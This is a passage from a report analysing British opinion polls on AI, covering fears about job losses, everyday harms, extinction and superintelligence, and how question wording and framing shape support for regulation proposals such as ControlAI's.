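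In the same survey, 69% were worried about the economic impact of job losses caused by AI, 57% thought AI would eliminate far more jobs than it created, and 22% thought jobs would disappear fast enough to cause civil unrest. Half thought that widespread losses, if they occurred, would be worse than a normal recession. The questionnaire's explanation for that answer was that AI "would keep improving" and take more jobs before workers could recover. Many of these people seem to fear what more capable AI will do, which is a worry about frontier AI, though not about extinction.

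Job loss may be better classified by its remedies than by its cause. Retraining, redundancy rights and the panel's proposed "tax pot" would help, and all of them deal with AI at the point where employers use it. Testing whether a model can help design a pathogen would not save anybody's job. On that basis, job loss belongs mostly with everyday harms. However, a rule that slowed or stopped the development of more capable systems might protect jobs as well as reduce catastrophic risk. A worried worker could reasonably support either approach, and the surveys included no question about which one workers would choose.

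People under 50 are also more likely than older people to think AI could put their job at risk. In June 2026 the Office for National Statistics (ONS) found that 47% of people aged 16 to 29 and 49% of those aged 30 to 49 thought so. This fell to 24% of those aged 50 to 69 and 4% of those aged 70 and over, many of whom have retired. The share of adults naming employment as an important issue facing the country had risen from 31% to 54% over the previous two years, though the ONS does not attribute this to AI.

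### The 2024 tracker

The CDEI had become DSIT's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit by the next round of the tracker, in summer 2024. The main chapters of DSIT's *Public attitudes to data and AI* (2024) contain no new figures on what people see as AI's greatest risks, so they do not show whether the public still ranked loss of control as highly after the Bletchley summit.

Other answers from the 4,947 online respondents had changed little. Two in five expected AI to harm job opportunities for people like them, compared with 43% a year earlier. When asked to choose up to three areas in which governments should manage AI carefully, 29% chose healthcare, 26% the military and 25% banking and finance, the three most common answers. These answers do not fit very well with either the view that the public prioritises everyday harms or the view that it prioritises catastrophic risk.

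DSIT also asked people for one word to describe how they felt about AI. "Scary" was the most common answer, as it had been in 2023. This was one of the few questions that people could answer in their own words, but the answers don't show why they felt that way. An analysis of social media posts suggests where some of the fear may have come from. News outlets often repeated a prominent technology figure's warnings of a threat to humanity, while posts from other accounts discussed surveillance, misinformation, fake media and cyber-attacks.

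### The 2025/2026 survey of 30,698 people

DSIT (2026) published the first results of its Public Engagement Survey in July. The department wrote to randomly chosen addresses across the UK and collected 30,698 usable responses, online and on paper, between November 2025 and March 2026. About 21% of the adults at those addresses took part. Even with a sample this large, the people who replied may differ from the majority who didn't.

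Large majorities agreed that government legislation was needed for each of four purposes:

- to make AI systems safer (80%)
- to improve transparency about how developers build AI systems (78%)
- to reduce bias in AI systems (71%)
- to prevent AI from replacing jobs (71%)

Safety came top, and 59% agreed strongly. But DSIT's questionnaire did not define "safer", so a parent thinking of a chatbot that talks to her child could give the same answer as someone afraid of an engineered pandemic. The 80% figure therefore does not show which kind of harm people want rules on. The result on jobs is clearer, and it is striking because no British government has proposed a law to stop AI replacing workers. As with the Ada Lovelace Institute's question about comfort, people could agree with all four statements without giving anything up.

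In a separate question, respondents could choose any number of concerns about AI from a list of 13, including "AI evolving to the point that it cannot be controlled". DSIT's commentary gives the most common answers as inaccurate information (74%), privacy and security (69%), false or misleading information (64%), job losses (63%), deepfakes (62%) and damage to creative or critical thinking (57%). It gives no figure for bias or loss of control, which suggests that no more than 57% chose loss of control.

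This survey is the best recent evidence that everyday harms worry the most people. It does not show which harms people consider most serious, because respondents could tick both deepfakes and uncontrollable AI without ranking them. In the 2023 tracker, which limited people to three choices, loss of control did comparatively well.

General unease about AI has grown. The ONS found that 38% of adults saw more risks than benefits in June 2026, up from 25% in August 2024. King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* puts the figure at 52% in the same month, up from 48% in October 2023. The ONS figure is probably lower partly because the ONS let people say that risks and benefits were equal, and 43% did.

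The ONS also asked how AI could harm people's own lives. The most common answers were that it makes fake news hard to spot (81%), uses personal data without consent (77%) and increases the chance of cybercrime (63%). Before answering, people read a description of AI that mentioned virtual assistants, shopping recommendations, chatbots, face recognition on phones, self-driving vehicles and medical tools. People who have just read that description and are asked about their own lives are more likely to think of scams than of superintelligence.

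## What polls on extinction and superintelligence found

YouGov, in its own polls and in polls for ControlAI, has asked about the dangers of advanced AI more directly than government departments and research institutes have. The share of people who appear to fear catastrophe ranges from 9% to 75%, depending on the question. Support for strict rules on powerful AI is higher and varies less, but most of it comes from questions that leave out the drawbacks of the proposed rules.

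### How many Britons think AI could end humanity?

YouGov asks people to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction from a list. Robots or AI were chosen by 5% in 2016 and 7% in February 2022. By mid-2023, after the release of ChatGPT and the experts' statement on extinction, 17% chose them. AI was the only cause whose share rose over those 15 months, but it remained well behind nuclear war (55%), climate change (38%) and pandemics (29%).

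The 17% who chose AI were answering a question about what might cause human extinction if it happened, so even people who thought extinction unlikely could choose AI. Only about one person in ten thought an extinction event was likely in their lifetime, a share no higher than the year before. The warnings of 2023 seem to have changed which causes people thought of, without making them expect extinction.

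In the same polling, 64% wanted the government to develop contingency plans for threats from robots and AI, up from 44% a year earlier and 27% in 2016. Almost as many, 62%, wanted plans for meteorites, so people evidently support preparing for disasters they don't expect. Contingency plans also differ from regulation because they prepare the state for an emergency without placing any duty on developers.

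When YouGov asked around the time of the Bletchley summit what first came to mind about AI, 18% said the risk to humanity's survival and 50% said its effect on everyday life, such as jobs and society. These figures had barely changed since May, when they were 17% and 52%, despite months of headlines about extinction.

The results are very different when people are asked about concern. In December 2025, YouGov found that 75% of adults were concerned that AI could eventually pose a threat to humanity, with 29% very concerned and 45% somewhat concerned (the figures don't add up exactly because of rounding). Another 20% were not very concerned or not concerned at all. Respondents may have taken "a threat to humanity" to mean extinction, but they might equally have been thinking of mass unemployment or of people losing the ability to think for themselves. People with only mild worries could also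 choose "somewhat concerned", so the 29% is a better guide to how many people feel strongly.

The research company Public First asked about probability instead. *What does the public think about AI?* (Dupont, Ali and colleagues, 2024) reports that 24% of UK adults saw a greater than 10% chance that superintelligence would cause human extinction within 100 years. That was ten percentage points more than for an asteroid and ten fewer than for climate change. A one-in-ten chance of everyone dying is enormous by the standards of other safety regulation, so people in this group have good reason to want strict rules even if they think humanity will probably survive.

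### Who names AI without a prompt?

All these questions mention AI before people answer. Rethink Priorities, a research group that works with foundations and non-profits, asked one that did not. In *British public perception of existential risks*, Elsey and Moss (2024) asked 1,452 adults in Great Britain to "list three things" they thought most likely to lead to human extinction in the next 100 years. People typed their own answers, a language model sorted them into categories, and a person checked the results.

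In results weighted to match the adult population, 9% named AI. Climate change came first at 58%, followed by nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction at 42% and pandemics at 37%. One in four named an asteroid, a solar flare or something else from space.

The difference between 9% and YouGov's 17% probably understates the effect of prompting. Most of Rethink Priorities' respondents gave three answers, whereas YouGov's seem to have chosen about two each, so AI had more chances to appear in the unprompted answers. Climate change and pandemics both scored higher in Rethink Priorities' survey than in YouGov's, but AI scored only about half as high. Elsey and Moss suggest that people may not think of AI as a cause of extinction until they see it on a list, or may think of it but worry about looking silly. The first explanation would mean that the fear has low salience, and the second that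 an unprompted question misses some people who hold it. The survey results don't distinguish between these explanations, and a year of news between the polls may also have made a difference.

The participants had signed up to a website that pays people to take part in research, and weighting by age, education and vote cannot correct for every difference between them and other adults. But they ranked the main dangers in much the same order as YouGov's respondents.

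| What the question measures | What people did | Result for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Salience of extinction risk | Said what first came to mind about AI (YouGov, 2023) | 18% said human survival |
| Unprompted ranking | Wrote down three likely causes of extinction (Elsey and Moss, 2024) | 9% named AI |
| Prompted ranking | Chose up to three causes from a list (YouGov, 2023) | 17% chose AI |
| Probability | Estimated the chance of extinction within 100 years (Dupont and colleagues, 2024) | 24% put it above 10% |
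| Prompted concern | Said how concerned they were about a threat to humanity (YouGov, 2025) | 75% were very or somewhat concerned |

These figures are compatible because each question measures something different. It doesn't follow from the 75% that most people have catastrophe on their minds, or from the 9% that the other 91% dismiss it. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI* warns more generally that survey results in this field depend heavily on framing, sampling and timing.

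Catastrophe came up more often when people had longer to talk. In April 2026, YouGov used an AI interviewer to hold 1,263 conversations, each of which began by asking people to imagine addressing the leaders of the world's biggest AI companies. Of the participants, 26% raised safety and catastrophic risk, a category that included military use as well as loss of control, while 32% raised fraud, deepfakes and other misuse, 31% raised employment, and 53% talked about everyday help and productivity. People who raised catastrophic risk mentioned it about six times each.

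That is the best sign so far that a sizeable minority think of catastrophic risk without a list to prompt them. But the participants had chosen to chat with an AI about AI, and YouGov does not present them as representative of the country. Inviting people to address the heads of AI companies may also make them think of the industry's largest ambitions, and the interviewer's follow-up questions varied between participants.

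Worry rose again later in the year. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* followed a week of prominent warnings in September. In the autumn, YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* reported that people were most concerned about privacy and trust, and that half of Britons used AI every week.

### ControlAI's polls on superintelligence

Fear of a danger doesn't tell a government what to do about it. ControlAI has twice commissioned YouGov to ask about specific rules. The first poll took place on 18 and 19 October 2023, two weeks before the summit. According to ControlAI's *Poll Reveals British Voters Overwhelmingly Favour Regulation* (2023), support for its main proposals was:

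- a ban on deepfakes: 86%, with 5% opposed
- legal liability for technology companies whose products cause harm: 79%
- a global watchdog to regulate AI: 78%, with 8% opposed
- an international treaty banning smarter-than-human AI: 60%
- slowing the growth of AI's capabilities: 57%, with 24% opposed

A measure against an everyday harm therefore drew the most support in a poll paid for by a group whose main concern is catastrophic risk. Its 26-point lead over the treaty does not measure priorities, though, because most people would lose nothing if Parliament banned fake images made without the subject's consent, while a total ban on smarter-than-human AI might mean giving up new medicines. Someone could consider such AI by far the greater threat and still hesitate to ban it.

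The second poll, in January 2025, focused on the most powerful systems. Perrigo reported that 87% would back a law requiring developers to prove their systems safe before release. ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025) also reports 82% support for mandatory testing of advanced models by AISI, 76% for monitoring large computer clusters, 74% for making AISI a regulator, as Labour had promised, and 71% for a licensing regime. Support for prohibitions depended on what the AI could do, with 75% in favour of prohibiting systems able to break out of their environment, 63% systems able to improve themselves repeatedly and 60% systems smarter than humans.

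In both polls, more people supported supervising developers than banning superintelligence outright. ControlAI can fairly claim majorities for both, but they are different policies. A government that gave AISI legal powers but let companies continue would satisfy the 74% who supported supervision and disappoint many of the 60% who supported a ban.

The most popular proposal, a duty to prove safety, is also the hardest to interpret. Like an independent regulator, it could cover everyday AI as well as frontier models. ControlAI's Andrea Miotti told Perrigo that companies should not pursue superintelligence "until we know how to prove that they're safe", which implies that nobody yet knows how. On that view, the law would be much stricter than it sounds, because it would stop superintelligence altogether. Many of the 87% who backed it probably had in mind something closer to a crash test for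 cars, which manufacturers expect to pass.

### What people agree to when a pollster proposes it

Some people tend to agree with whatever a questionnaire puts to them, which survey researchers call acquiescence. Agreeing takes less effort than thinking of an objection, and a proposal to make a technology safer sounds reasonable on first hearing. Dupont and colleagues found majority support for introducing at least ten AI policies immediately, but 56% also agreed that the country needed to move cautiously before creating new laws on AI. Someone can hold both views, but together they would give a minister conflicting guidance.

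Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a proposal whatever one thinks of it, could account for the majority in favour of banning smarter-than-human AI, but not for the larger majority in favour of proof of safety. If 20% of the sample agreed with every proposal automatically, the 60% support for a ban would fall to half of the remaining respondents, since (60 − 20) ÷ (100 − 20) = 0.5. For the 87% support for proof of safety to fall to half, 74% of the sample would have to be agreeing automatically, which is not plausible.

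Respondents in 2023 also distinguished between the proposals, with three times as many opposing slowing AI down as opposing a global watchdog. A tendency to agree with any proposal would raise support for both by a similar amount, so the ranking of ControlAI's proposals is more trustworthy than the exact percentages.

The answers on offer can also change a result. ControlAI's poll proposed slowing the growth of AI's capabilities, and 57% supported the idea. Public First offered a choice between speeding up, keeping the present pace and slowing down. More than a third chose to slow down, more than a third chose the present pace and a small minority chose to speed up. Apparently, some people who support a slowdown when a pollster suggests one are content with the present pace when they can choose it.

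ControlAI also presented its proposals without obvious drawbacks. In the 2025 poll, people preferred a government-supervised framework "designed to prevent potential dangers" to the current unregulated approach. But that description included a benefit of regulation and no drawback, such as higher prices, delayed medicines or another country gaining a lead.

Public First tested the last of these by asking people to choose between staying at the technological frontier and developing AI responsibly, even if that meant "letting other countries like China take the lead". The public split almost evenly, with 39% for the frontier and 43% for responsible development. This split seriously weakens the case for treating 87% or 74% as a mandate for rules that Britain would adopt alone. It matters less for the treaty in ControlAI's 2023 poll, because a treaty that worked would bind China as well.

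Another set of trade-offs produced a clearer preference for regulation. Diffusion's *UK AI Compass* draws on focus groups and a YouGov survey of 2,911 UK adults in December 2025. People chose between safety and economic opportunity in six policy areas, including independent oversight, copyright and child safety, and overwhelmingly favoured more active regulation. The difference may be because economic growth persuades fewer people than rivalry with China does, or because opinion has hardened since Public First's research in 2024. Diffusion partnered with the Minderoo Foundation, an Australian philanthropy, and tested which political messages appealed to voters, so its survey calls for some of the same caution as ControlAI's. Most of the policy areas it names also concern AI's present effects more than superintelligence.

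### Opinions about an unfamiliar subject

Many respondents knew little about what they were judging. In YouGov's polling at the time of the summit, only 7% said they had a great deal of understanding of what AI is, and about half said they had little or none. Yet 74% of people in ControlAI's poll that month thought companies should have to register large training runs, the computing work that produces a new model. If the two samples were alike, at least a fifth of the public supported registration despite reporting little or no understanding of AI. In a 2024 Public First poll, 40% said they had not known that leading AI companies were trying to build superintelligence.

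An opinion can have value without technical knowledge. People who know no pharmacology still want proof that a medicine is safe, and the wish for someone to check a powerful technology before its release is just as easy to understand. Knowledge matters more when the choice is between licensing, registration and a ban, because people who answer a poll in seconds, unlike members of a deliberative panel, have no time to consider how these differ.

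ControlAI points out that its 2023 poll offered a "don't know" option and that relatively few people chose it (18% on registering training runs and 20% on regulating how companies create models). The option lets people avoid inventing an opinion, but it doesn't stop them from guessing. In April 2026, the Policy Institute at King's College London asked the public about statements on AI, such as whether it was positive for humanity, and between a quarter and a third chose "don't know". Those statements needed less technical knowledge than a question about training runs, yet more people answered "don't know", which suggests that some of ControlAI's respondents were reacting to the general idea of regulation.

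### Do independent polls agree with ControlAI's?

The main reply to these objections is that researchers with no stake in ControlAI's campaign have found support for similar rules. Public First is a useful check because its report, if anything, leans away from ControlAI's position. In the foreword, an analyst at the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, looks forward to widespread use of AI. Three of Public First's proposals closely resemble ControlAI's.

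| Proposal | Support in ControlAI's polls | Support in Public First's poll, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| An international body to oversee AI | 78% (2023) | 68% |
| Legal liability for AI companies | 79% (2023) | 70% |
| Monitoring of large-scale computing | 76% (2025) | 63% |

Support was 9 to 13 points lower in Public First's poll, but a clear majority backed each proposal. Part of the difference may come from the answer options, since Public First let people say that a policy was unnecessary now but might be needed later. The wording and dates also differed. Even if ControlAI's choice of questions caused the whole gap, subtracting 13 points from its 2025 results would leave 74% support for proof of safety and 61% for AISI as a regulator.

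The same deduction would reduce support for banning smarter-than-human AI to 47%. Public First didn't ask the same question, but in its poll just 21% thought that trying to create a superintelligence was a good idea, and 70% thought people would use one to make new weapons. Only 17% wanted an immediate ban on new AI research, while 40% called that a bad idea. This doesn't contradict ControlAI's result, because a ban on all research would stop far more than superintelligence. The two polls show that the public is wary of superintelligence and wants AI research to continue, but not whether a majority would still support a ban after hearing the case against it.

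Support also crosses party lines. In 2023, ControlAI found that more than 70% of Conservative, Labour and Liberal Democrat voters wanted public policy to prevent AI from rapidly acquiring superhuman abilities. In the EU referendum groups, 69% of Leave voters and 60% of Remain voters supported the proposed treaty, although Leave voters might have seemed less likely to favour international rules. Overall support was also 60%, so it must have been lower among people who had not voted in the referendum, some of whom had been too young.

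This breadth means that a party could back such rules without dividing its own supporters. It does little to answer the doubts about method, because a one-sided question could win agreement from Conservative and Labour voters alike. Public First asked about a trade-off, whether to stay ahead of China or develop AI responsibly, and found that disagreement over it also cut across party lines.

Distrust of the industry may explain some of the demand for rules. Only 9% of people in the January 2025 poll trusted technology chief executives to act in the public interest when discussing AI regulation. But many of the people who want a regulator also doubt that the government can provide a good one. In 2023, YouGov found that just 14% were confident that present and future British governments could regulate AI effectively, while 18% expected the companies developing it to behave responsibly.
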